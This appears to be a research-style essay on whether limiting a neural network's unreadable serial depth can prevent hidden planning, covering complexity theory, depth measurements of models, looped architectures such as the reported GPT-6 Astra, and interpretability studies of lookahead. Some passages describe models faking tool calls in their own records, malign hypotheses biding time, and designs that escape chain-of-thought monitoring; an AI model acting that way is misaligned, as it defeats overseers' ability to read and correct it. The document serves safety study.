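Even if someone proved that NC and P differ, we would learn little about any particular network. The classes describe how circuits grow with input length, but an actual network has a fixed size, depth and maximum input length. A circuit with 1,000 layers counts as constant depth, so it belongs with AC⁰ or TC⁰. But 1,000 is more than (log n)² for inputs up to about three billion bits long, so on any input it is likely to receive, the circuit may have enough depth for an algorithm that formally requires NC.

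Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), also by Fortnow, makes a similar point about P and NP. Even if the classes are equal, the algorithm that proves it could be too slow to use, and if they differ, existing programs could still work well on the problems people care about. Similarly, a separation of NC and P would not settle whether a given network can plan well enough in the situations it will encounter.

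A depth limit does not restrict what a circuit can compute if its size is unlimited, because the circuit can use the table of answers that Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out. Apart from NOT gates at the bottom, the table needs only two layers, with an AND gate for each input whose answer is yes and one OR gate to combine them. For 20-bit inputs the circuit needs at most about a million AND gates, but for 100-bit inputs it could need 10³⁰.

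In a less artificial example from Liu and colleagues, the task is to work out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. A circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs and repeat this on the results, so ten shuffles take four rounds. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, so a table with an answer for every series of ten would have 120¹⁰ entries, or about 6 × 10²⁰. Liu and colleagues suggest that a constant-depth circuit would in effect have to memorise such a table. A limit on size makes that impossible for long inputs, but still allows a table that covers only the cases likely to arise.

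### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that depth is often the limit that matters. According to their serial scaling hypothesis, progress on many important machine learning tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling systems that change over time, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one that takes the same total work. A team can divide up the easy puzzles, but in the hard one each number depends on those already filled in.

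One of their P-complete examples is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row changes according to eight simple rules about itself and its two neighbours. No known method can predict a cell many steps ahead in general without a long sequence of calculations. The same is true of the simulated universes in Xu's essay, such as those that run on the Game of Life. A shallow circuit of practical size is therefore unlikely to be able to run one long enough for a scheming civilisation to appear, but a short program in a total language could.

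They also prove a theorem about planning, based on an artificial environment. An agent sees a circuit, with its inputs, beside a simple chain of gates of known length. It first chooses one of the two, then selects gates from it one at a time. If every selected gate outputs 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest one; otherwise it is zero. To make a good first choice, the agent has to know roughly how far up the circuit the 1s reach. Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating this to within any fixed factor is P-complete.

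The proof of the theorem uses a good agent to get the rough estimate. We offer the agent the same circuit against chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all at once, and see where its preference switches from the circuit to the chain. If the agent were a parallel algorithm, the whole procedure would be parallel too, which is impossible if NC and P differ. So if they differ, then for any parallel policy and any fraction of the best possible reward, some environment of this kind leaves the policy with less than that fraction.

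The theorem applies to value functions too, so a planner cannot always make up for a short search with good estimates, because computing those estimates can itself require depth. In these environments, no parallel value function is accurate to within a fixed factor everywhere, and an agent that only follows its estimates can do arbitrarily badly.

The experiments that Liu and colleagues cite suggest the same conclusion, though not all of them separate the effect of depth from that of size. In the board game Hex, programs that searched more positions before moving played better, but a bigger search also uses more total computation. In a simulated humanoid walking task, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096, even though the shallower network had roughly 128 times as many connections between its layers. This could partly reflect how easily each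 network trains. On mathematics questions, language models did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among several short ones that used the same number of tokens. That comparison holds total computation roughly fixed, but voting is a weak form of parallel work because the separate attempts cannot use each other's results.

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem concerns the worst case, and they list several ways around it. NC might turn out to equal P. A model might use a longer serial computation when it acts. A slow learning process might discover a good policy and then compress it into a fast one. The theorem does not rule this out because it assumes a simple procedure for writing out the circuit, while training a neural network can involve far more serial computation than any later run of it. Some applications can also tolerate terrible results in rare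 cases.

A malign hypothesis may be such an application. It needs an opportunity it can detect and exploit with its available depth, and it can predict honestly until one arrives. A model of a person, by contrast, has to predict what the person does whenever the data require it, including when the person has worked through a long chain of dependent steps.

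## The fixed depth of a transformer and the ways around it

Most language models already work under a depth limit, because every forward pass of a transformer goes through the same number of layers. The model processes all the tokens in a prompt at once, and at each layer a mechanism called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention can only pass on what the layer below has computed, so information moves up a layer each time it moves to a later token. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of dependent calculations can therefore pass through at most 60 layers before the next token comes out, whether the prompt has ten words or a million.

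### What one pass can compute

Each layer multiplies, divides and exponentiates numbers of limited precision, and adds up long lists of them. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do all of this, so a fixed stack of layers amounts to such a circuit and can solve only problems in TC⁰. Researchers first proved this upper bound for numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, then extended it to much higher precision, as London and Kanade recount in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. If the precision stays constant, the bound tightens to AC⁰, the class for constant-depth circuits without majority gates.

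The upper bound leaves open how much of TC⁰ a transformer can reach. A transformer computes at the positions of its tokens, so a short input limits how much it can compute. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots after the question, add more positions. London and Kanade proved that with a polynomial number of them, a transformer can compute everything in AC⁰ at constant precision and everything in TC⁰ at logarithmic precision. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) also proved that transformers with filler tokens can reach TC⁰, using a slightly idealised form of attention.

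London and Kanade's construction can perform a game search. It assigns one filler token to each gate and each wire of a circuit. One transformer layer copies the results of finished gates onto the wires, and the next combines the wires at each new gate, so the transformer needs two layers for each layer of gates. If the small game of left and right moves ended only in wins and losses, its circuit would have seven gates, fourteen wires and a depth of three. The transformer would need 21 filler tokens and six layers to evaluate it.

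If every position has 35 moves, the number of tokens limits this method long before the number of layers does. Looking four moves ahead takes more than 1.5 million wires, so a million filler tokens would cover only three moves. A real network could do better because it holds thousands of numbers at each token, but filler can only make a search wider.

London and Kanade also trained two-layer networks to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The networks learned the task with filler tokens but appeared unable to learn it without them. Filler still can't replace depth, because at constant precision, for any fixed number of layers, transformers with some larger fixed number of layers can solve problems that the shallower ones cannot, even if both get polynomially many filler tokens.

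### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, often several times, before it produces a token. This adds depth without adding parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of repetitions grow with the input length n and proved that, with enough filler, about (log n)ᵈ repetitions give exactly the class TCᵈ, whose circuits have majority gates, polynomial size and a depth of about (log n)ᵈ. The union of these classes over all d is NC. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that at constant precision the same amount of looping gives ACᵈ, whose circuits have no majority gates.

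Even a depth proportional to log n makes a large difference to planning. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that this depth is enough to determine whether a route connects two points in a network. Path doubling is one way to do this. If each repetition of a looped block carried out one round of path doubling, the planner's reach would double each time, provided the model had room for the table of states.

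A transformer that loops a polylogarithmic number of times stays within NC, so if NC and P differ, it still cannot compute the best policies for some decisions that involve chance. These results also assume that the model carries its whole internal state from one repetition to the next. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that when models keep only a limited state, memory becomes the limiting resource.

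### Counting the steps people cannot read

Complexity classes do not distinguish between different fixed numbers of layers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count steps in individual models. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can run without a human-readable step.

They allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number, and the function may consist of several smooth pieces. For a network that computes a function f and has S parameters, they define

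```
Depth(f) = min  max  length(P)
            C    P
```

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f with a number of gates polynomial in S, and P ranges over the paths from input to output in C. The condition on size excludes giant tables of answers.

To apply this to a language model, they join all its forward passes into one large circuit, with each output token wired into the passes that follow. They then mark the readable points, which for an ordinary language model are its tokens. A function f_u calculates each readable point u from earlier readable points. The opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(f_u) over all these points.

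The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. A hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The output unit does the same but keeps negative totals. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because gates can add two pairs in parallel and then add the two sums.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
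|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Nine is only an upper bound on the depth, since a different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. Here the true depth is 1, because the network with its weights fixed computes a piecewise-linear function from one number to another, and the rules allow any such function as a single gate. A network with thousands of inputs has no such easy shortcut, and finding its shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so the published figures for real models are upper bounds too.

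For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Parameters | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

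Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a version with more powerful gates, which can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, and a cap of 10²⁶ gates. These gates reduce the bound for the smallest Gemma model to 1,954, less than half the earlier figure, so comparisons between models need a common set of gates. For a standard transformer, Redwood puts the depth at roughly

```
layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)
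```

where D is the width, the number of values the network holds for each token between layers. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160 steps.

Among open models with a readable chain of thought, Redwood found none deeper than 17,000 steps, and it would be surprised if any closed model exceeded twice that depth. Depth has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. If this continues, Redwood expects depth to double every three to four years.

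A high figure does not always mean more capacity to plan. Redwood attributes 12,200 steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, to a procedure that repeatedly rescales sets of sixteen numbers. The procedure has no learned parameters and could not carry out a plan, and Redwood considers its large contribution a flaw in the measure.

### Designs that lengthen the unreadable chain

The bound depends on information returning to the first layer only as text. Several designs remove that condition or add layers before the text appears. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width and T is the number of tokens. The growth rates omit constant factors.

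| Design | Growth of the longest unreadable chain |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| All layers looped k times | kL(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent blocks instead of attention | (L + T) log D |
| Loops that share a cache across passes | in proportion to T |
| K continuous latent thoughts | KL(log T + log D) |
| Opaque memory that persists between queries | no bound in terms of L, D and T |

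A recurrent block passes a hidden state from each token to the next at the same layer, so a chain of computation can run along the text as well as up through the layers. With 60 layers and 100,000 tokens, the chain could include up to 100,060 steps, compared with 60 in a standard transformer. However, some recurrent designs have state updates that circuits can combine in parallel, much as they can combine a series of shuffles in pairs. Redwood Research puts Mamba in this category and counts its depth as only moderately higher than a transformer's.

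Continuous latent thoughts lengthen the chain much more. In this approach, used by Meta's COCONUT method, the model feeds its final internal state directly back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. A thousand such thoughts would increase the depth of the 60-layer example from 5,160 to 5.16 million steps, with no readable text in between.

Sharing a cache can have a similar effect in a looped model. The cache stores the information that attention uses from earlier tokens, normally with a separate entry for each pass through the loop. To save memory, a designer might allow ten passes per token but only five entries, so that the sixth pass overwrites the first pass's entry. The next token's first pass would then read a result from the previous token's sixth pass. The chain of dependent passes grows by about five with every token, so after 1,000 tokens it is about 5,000 passes long,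 although no token goes through the loop more than ten times. A low loop count therefore guarantees a low total depth only if the cache keeps the passes separate.

Opaque memory removes the bound. If a model can store its internal activations, read them later, work on them and store the result, each item in memory can build on all the previous ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that counting the writes to memory would restore a bound, but probably one too high to be reassuring. Groups of models that exchange internal states would create long chains of computation in the same way.

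### Reasoning in writing

A chain of thought also adds depth, but passes every result through text. Each new token goes back in at the first layer, where the model can build on it in another full pass. If the example 60-layer model writes 10,000 tokens, it can run up to 51.6 million steps in sequence. Its opaque serial depth is still 5,160, because no unreadable stretch is longer than one pass. Redwood Research notes that this remains true if the model replaces its earlier text with a written summary, keeps written notes or exchanges written messages with other models.

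Written reasoning also lets a transformer exceed the complexity limits on a single pass. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that a chain of thought of polynomial length lets transformers solve every problem in P, including finding the best policy for a Markov decision process. So a fixed number of layers limits the planning a language model can do between one written token and the next, but places no useful limit on how much it can do in total.

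A learner that has to predict the next word of an existing document directly gets a single pass to do it. If it may write notes first, an honest model of a slow thinker can get the depth it needs, but so can a malign planner, and protection then depends on people reading the notes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an opportunity for AI safety, because monitors can look for intent to misbehave in the written reasoning. Redwood Research adds that the most worrying projects, such as a plot to gain power after training, seem to need a lot of serial thought. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but it may still have to develop one of them step by step.

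However, the unwritten part of a plan may not need to be long. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face, and some faked tool calls (requests to other software) in their own records. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* concludes that evading oversight may take less hidden reasoning than its author had thought. A model could work out how to fake a tool call, then use fake calls to gain more room to think without supervision, so it would not need to complete its whole plan in one pass.

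Low opaque depth also doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle hide computation undetectably in ordinary-looking text. Under Redwood's definition, tokens still count as readable if later training makes the reasoning garbled, as long as the model first learned those tokens from ordinary human material. Companies can use this definition to calculate depth before training, but not to determine whether a monitor will understand the resulting text.

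*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that one extra loop and a written chain of thought together improved results on difficult reasoning tasks by more than the sum of their separate gains. The proposed explanation is that writing divides the problem into steps, while looping improves the calculation within each step. Developers therefore have a reason to increase unreadable depth even in models that reason in writing.

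### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used looped layers. Its podcast page, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, describes the architecture as a security risk. The report caused alarm because OpenAI had relied on chain-of-thought monitoring to detect misbehaviour. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Other experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors adopting the technique and taking it further.

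Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that the "depth of the computation graph" for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied looping. He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

If the statement is accurate and covers the whole unreadable chain, Astra is far from the millions of steps that latent thoughts could allow. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once. Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, thought it highly likely that Astra used some looping, but noted that OpenAI could have doubled the depth by adding ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that the model has three or four loops.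 But Pachocki did not define depth in the post or say whether the figure covered one token or a whole answer, and that difference matters if the model shares its cache between passes.

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a further problem raised by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The statement would be true of a model with a "dial" for the number of loops, currently set low, that OpenAI could easily turn up. Some published models work this way. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. Larger models have tended to use fewer loops, though. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest of these published models at 20 billion parameters, uses two. This trend suggests many loops may not be the best use of computing power.

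The savings from looping are also uncertain. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka explains that looping saves memory because the model stores fewer weights, but running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different ones. Raschka also describes a more closely matched comparison, published in September 2026, in which looping reduced training computation by an estimated 7% to 18%. With savings of that size, companies would still have a commercial reason to use looping, but a weaker one.

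Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether a depth in this range offers any protection. Irving had asked specialists in circuit complexity about the argument, and they all thought a depth bound has to be very low to achieve much. Irving called a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". If that is right, the standard models people treat as a safe baseline may already be too deep for theory to rule out dangerous planning.

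In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors' reasoning. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks greater depth could be a significant factor. Raschka points instead to Astra's shorter, less informative reasoning, which could simply result from a more capable model making fewer mistakes.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 6, 2026) gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on this kind of monitoring. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Models can get smarter in this last way without more depth, if the network's estimates improve.

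## Planning measured inside one forward pass

Complexity theory sets upper bounds on what a transformer could compute in one pass, but a trained network may use only part of that capacity. To measure how much networks plan in practice, researchers have examined their activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Chess is convenient for this because a chess engine can identify the best line of play, and researchers can then check whether the activations encode the later moves in that line.

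### Chess moves two turns ahead

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search through moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, and even without search it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so researchers can see which squares hold the information it depends on.

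In one test puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. Giving away the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, so if the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about h4 before it outputs the move to g6.

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles. They discarded those that the full Leela network got wrong and those that a weaker version could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for the easier ones. About 22,500 remained.

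Their main technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a network into another. For each puzzle they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered the full network's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the full network on the original board, replaced its activations at one square with those from the altered board, and measured the change in the odds of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) lowered those odds, on average, by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

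Each layer also contains attention heads, which pass information between squares in different patterns. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. This connection is one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the odds enough to turn a 50% probability into 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 values to zero together reduced the odds far less.

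Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from the network's activations. Given the first move's landing square, the probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. A probe trained the same way on a copy of Leela with random parameters reached only 15%, so the first probe was mostly reading information that the trained network had computed rather than solving the puzzles itself.

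These experiments followed one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not show whether the network compares several. They also covered only hard puzzles that the network solved. In 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square. When the reply is obvious, looking three moves ahead involves very little branching.

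### Longer lines and overridden answers

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move their accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network. Patching the fifth move's landing square changed the answer noticeably in most types of puzzle and hardly at all in others. The head that linked the third move to the first also linked the fifth move to the first when the landing squares followed a similar pattern. Training therefore seems to have produced a mechanism that works at several distances, rather than a separate rule for each.

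Cruz also looked at 609 positions in which Leela gave two first moves roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it were comparing their consequences. But Cruz could not determine whether Leela was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. For a depth limit meant to prevent planning, the difference matters mainly in unfamiliar positions, because in familiar ones a pattern matcher that reliably gives the move a search would have found is just as useful to a hypothesis with a goal.

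The lookahead probably comes from Leela's training. An earlier version of the program played games with its full search, and the network learned to predict which moves that search would favour. Liu and colleagues listed this kind of compression among the ways around their theorem on planning.

A network may look ahead correctly and still give the wrong answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would output if its calculation stopped at each layer in turn. They found many "forgotten puzzles", in which stopping at an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. Under selection rules much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they counted 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

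Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that the lookahead was still working. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

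The winning moves were mostly sacrifices, and the last layers tended to replace them with quieter, safer moves. To test whether a preference for safe play was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in the next-to-last layer to make the network put less emphasis on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The search that supplies Leela's training targets put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move in the forgotten puzzles, so the training objective was not the cause. The preference for safe play is presumably useful in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

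Hidden planning is hard to test for by looking at answers, because a model that gives a poor or harmless answer may still have worked out a better plan internally. A small change to its activations, or perhaps an unusual input, could make it use that plan.

Sandmann and colleagues also had the layers play games against each other. Choosing moves from the output three layers before the end gave a rating of 1,117, compared with 2,268 for the full network. A 12-layer network trained from the beginning would organise its work differently and would probably play much better than a 15-layer network stopped after layer 12, so the 1,151-point gap does not show how much weaker a chess network built with three fewer layers would be.

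### Tracing a path through a star graph

Chess positions contain many clues that a model could use instead of searching. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a task with almost no such clues, which was finding a path in a star graph. A star graph has several branches of equal length extending from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the central point and the point at the end of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch.

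Suppose the centre is 5 and the three branches run 9–2–7, 3–8–1 and 6–4–12. If the target is 1, the model can trace back from 1 to 8, then to 3, then to the centre, so the answer is 3. Xu and colleagues count this as three latent steps. The numbers are random labels and the branches look alike near the centre, so a model that doesn't connect the target to the centre can only guess and will be right a third of the time.

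Each model trained on problems of only one length and learned only from the final answer. The researchers did not let the models write any reasoning, and they switched reasoning off for GPT-5.4.

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest path solved above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 steps |
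| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

(Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a particular task.)

Larger models handled extra branches much better. The small transformer failed with ten branches even at three steps, while every fine-tuned language model solved that version almost perfectly. But their greater size added at most two steps of planning depth.

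The figures in the table are generous because a model passed a given length if it did detectably better than chance, even by a small margin, with any one of five branch counts. GPT-5.4, whose limit was seven steps, already made many mistakes at six. It scored between 0.36 and 0.76 there, depending on the number of branches, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The measured limits may also be too low. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, and Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only 100 training problems, compared with 2,000 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and 10,000 for the smaller ones. They acknowledge that more data might raise the limit, though extra data did not get the open models past theirs. The GPT-5.4 version they tested is from March 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and its successors. Pachocki has said that newer models are much smarter even without written reasoning,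 which is a reason to expect higher scores from them.

At five steps, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches but no better than chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o was nearly perfect with two, three, five and ten branches but failed with four. A network that can handle ten branches presumably has the capacity for four, so limited capacity does not seem to explain these results. Whether a particular training run succeeded may have been partly luck.

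### What a network can represent and what training finds

Xu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing representational capacity from discovery. A network has the capacity for a strategy if some setting of its parameters would carry it out, but discovery requires training to find such a setting. Training usually works by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each intended to improve the model's answers slightly. In the star graph, a network that correctly traces two of the four steps still has to guess, so training doesn't reward its partial progress.

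The way the models learned fits this explanation. They first learned to name any point next to the centre, which was enough to match chance. Successful models then jumped to nearly perfect accuracy. When the small transformer failed, it memorised its training problems and remained at chance on new ones.

Models could also carry out longer searches than they could discover through training. Language models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some trained only on five-step problems solved problems of up to eight steps at above-chance rates. In Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of the errors on longer problems were points on the correct branch but too far from the centre, as would happen if the model traced backwards from the target and stopped too soon.

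When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out its path from the target to the centre, it learned to solve twenty-step problems, the longest they tried, in 20 training updates. They then gradually removed the written steps during training, so that the small transformer had to do the same work internally. With two branches, it reached six latent steps, twice as many as it had discovered on its own. The method worked less well with more branches.

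Saparov, Pawar and colleagues had already found much longer searches in a tiny six-layer network (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024). The network again had to name the next point on the way to a goal, but the graphs were more varied, with up to 41 points and one-way connections. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly how far the network has to search before it can rule out the wrong paths. They trained the network on equal numbers of problems at every lookahead from 1 to 20, and it learned to solve nearly all of them.

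Training on a mixture of difficulties was essential. In ordinary random graphs, most problems need a lookahead of only one or two, and a network trained on those did poorly on problems that needed five. When Saparov and colleagues capped the training mixture at a lookahead of 12, the network could search to 13 and 14 but no further.

Tracing how information moved between layers showed that the network had learned a form of path doubling, in which each layer merged sets of reachable points into larger ones. Six layers could in principle cover 64 steps. The trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have, because it had more layers than its training problems required.

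Short problems probably help because every step of the search is the same operation. Learning one step from easy problems improves the network's score immediately, and training can then improve it further by repeating the operation. If the network is trained only on eight-step problems, its answers don't improve until it has learned the whole sequence.

The two studies differ in other ways too, so the mixture of difficulties may not explain the whole gap. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training examples, while the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* was trained on 100,000, each repeated up to 500 times. Saparov's network also let every token receive information from later tokens as well as earlier ones, which makes it easier to combine connections listed in a random order.

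Even with graded training, fewer runs succeeded as Saparov and colleagues increased the maximum graph size, until success became extremely rare. Larger networks did not learn the search more reliably, and letting the network write intermediate steps did not solve the problem on larger graphs. These were small networks trained only on this task, so the results are weak evidence of what a large language model might learn from a much broader set of problems.

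The original proposal limits the hypothesis class, which restricts capacity but not discovery. The idealised learner that worried Christiano gives weight to every hypothesis in its class, including those that gradient descent would never find, so the relevant result for that learner is the twenty-step search in a six-layer network. For a language model trained by gradient descent, the difficulty of discovery may offer some extra protection, but this depends on the training data. Human writing contains easy and hard problems of the same kind, often with the intermediate steps written out, so it may act as graded training without anyone intending it.

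### Rhymes and other words chosen in advance

Ordinary text rarely comes with a known correct plan, so researchers have looked for cases where an early word depends on a later one. Rhyming poetry is the best-known example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit".

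Lindsey and colleagues broke the activations down into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word therefore influenced the words leading up to it.

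Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into a general test. They point out that a probe can often predict a model's later words even if the model has no plan. For example, a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but doesn't need to plan. They therefore say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it both to produce that word or idea (forward planning) and to prepare a suitable context for it (backward planning).

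In the simplest test, the model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "accountant", so the next word has to be "an". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest correctly produced "an" more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always produced "a".

Hanna and Ameisen found features for the later word in these models. Removing the features made correct answers less likely when the right word was "an". Multiplying them by five when a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller models therefore had part of the mechanism but did not use it reliably. However, the test involves planning only one word ahead, and choosing an article requires very little search.

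Qwen did much less planning in rhyming couplets. The largest model produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen altered its rhyme features at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. Most of the time, the required rhyme had little influence on the line until near its end, when the model retrieved the sound from the previous line. They also found a few features that prepared short phrases, such as "in the night", and these had more effect in larger models.

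Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. The model wrote a line ending in "habit", but the researchers found no sign that it had chosen the word in advance. They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed toward a later word and suppressing it changed the next word and the words in between, and removed the later word.

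They also applied the test to 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which the program calls item 1. When the model wrote a comma partway through the instruction, it was already preparing to write that 1. When the researchers suppressed the relevant feature, the model closed the bracket instead and produced a program that failed.

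Nainani and colleagues compared this model with its version from before instruction tuning. The earlier version solved all 11 tasks in the improvised group but only 7 of the 13 in the planned group. In some failures it had planned toward the wrong word. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have improved the choice of plan without creating the ability to plan. The 36 unclassified tasks leave a lot of room for error, partly because suppressing a feature sometimes made the model produce nonsense, which could happen whether or not it had a plan.

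In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) extended the rhyme tests to many more models by developing simpler methods that do not require breaking activations down into features. They could change a later rhyme, or the answer to a question, by altering activations earlier in the text, and this worked across a range of models.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models store the rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, and whether they use it from there. They examined Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The replacement had almost no effect on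 the other models, which continued to use the last word of the first line to choose the rhyme.

The finding for Gemma-3-27B rests on five pairs of prompts with 20 attempts each, and the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The experiment shows where the model gets its rhyme, but not whether it has compared several possible lines and chosen the one with the best ending.

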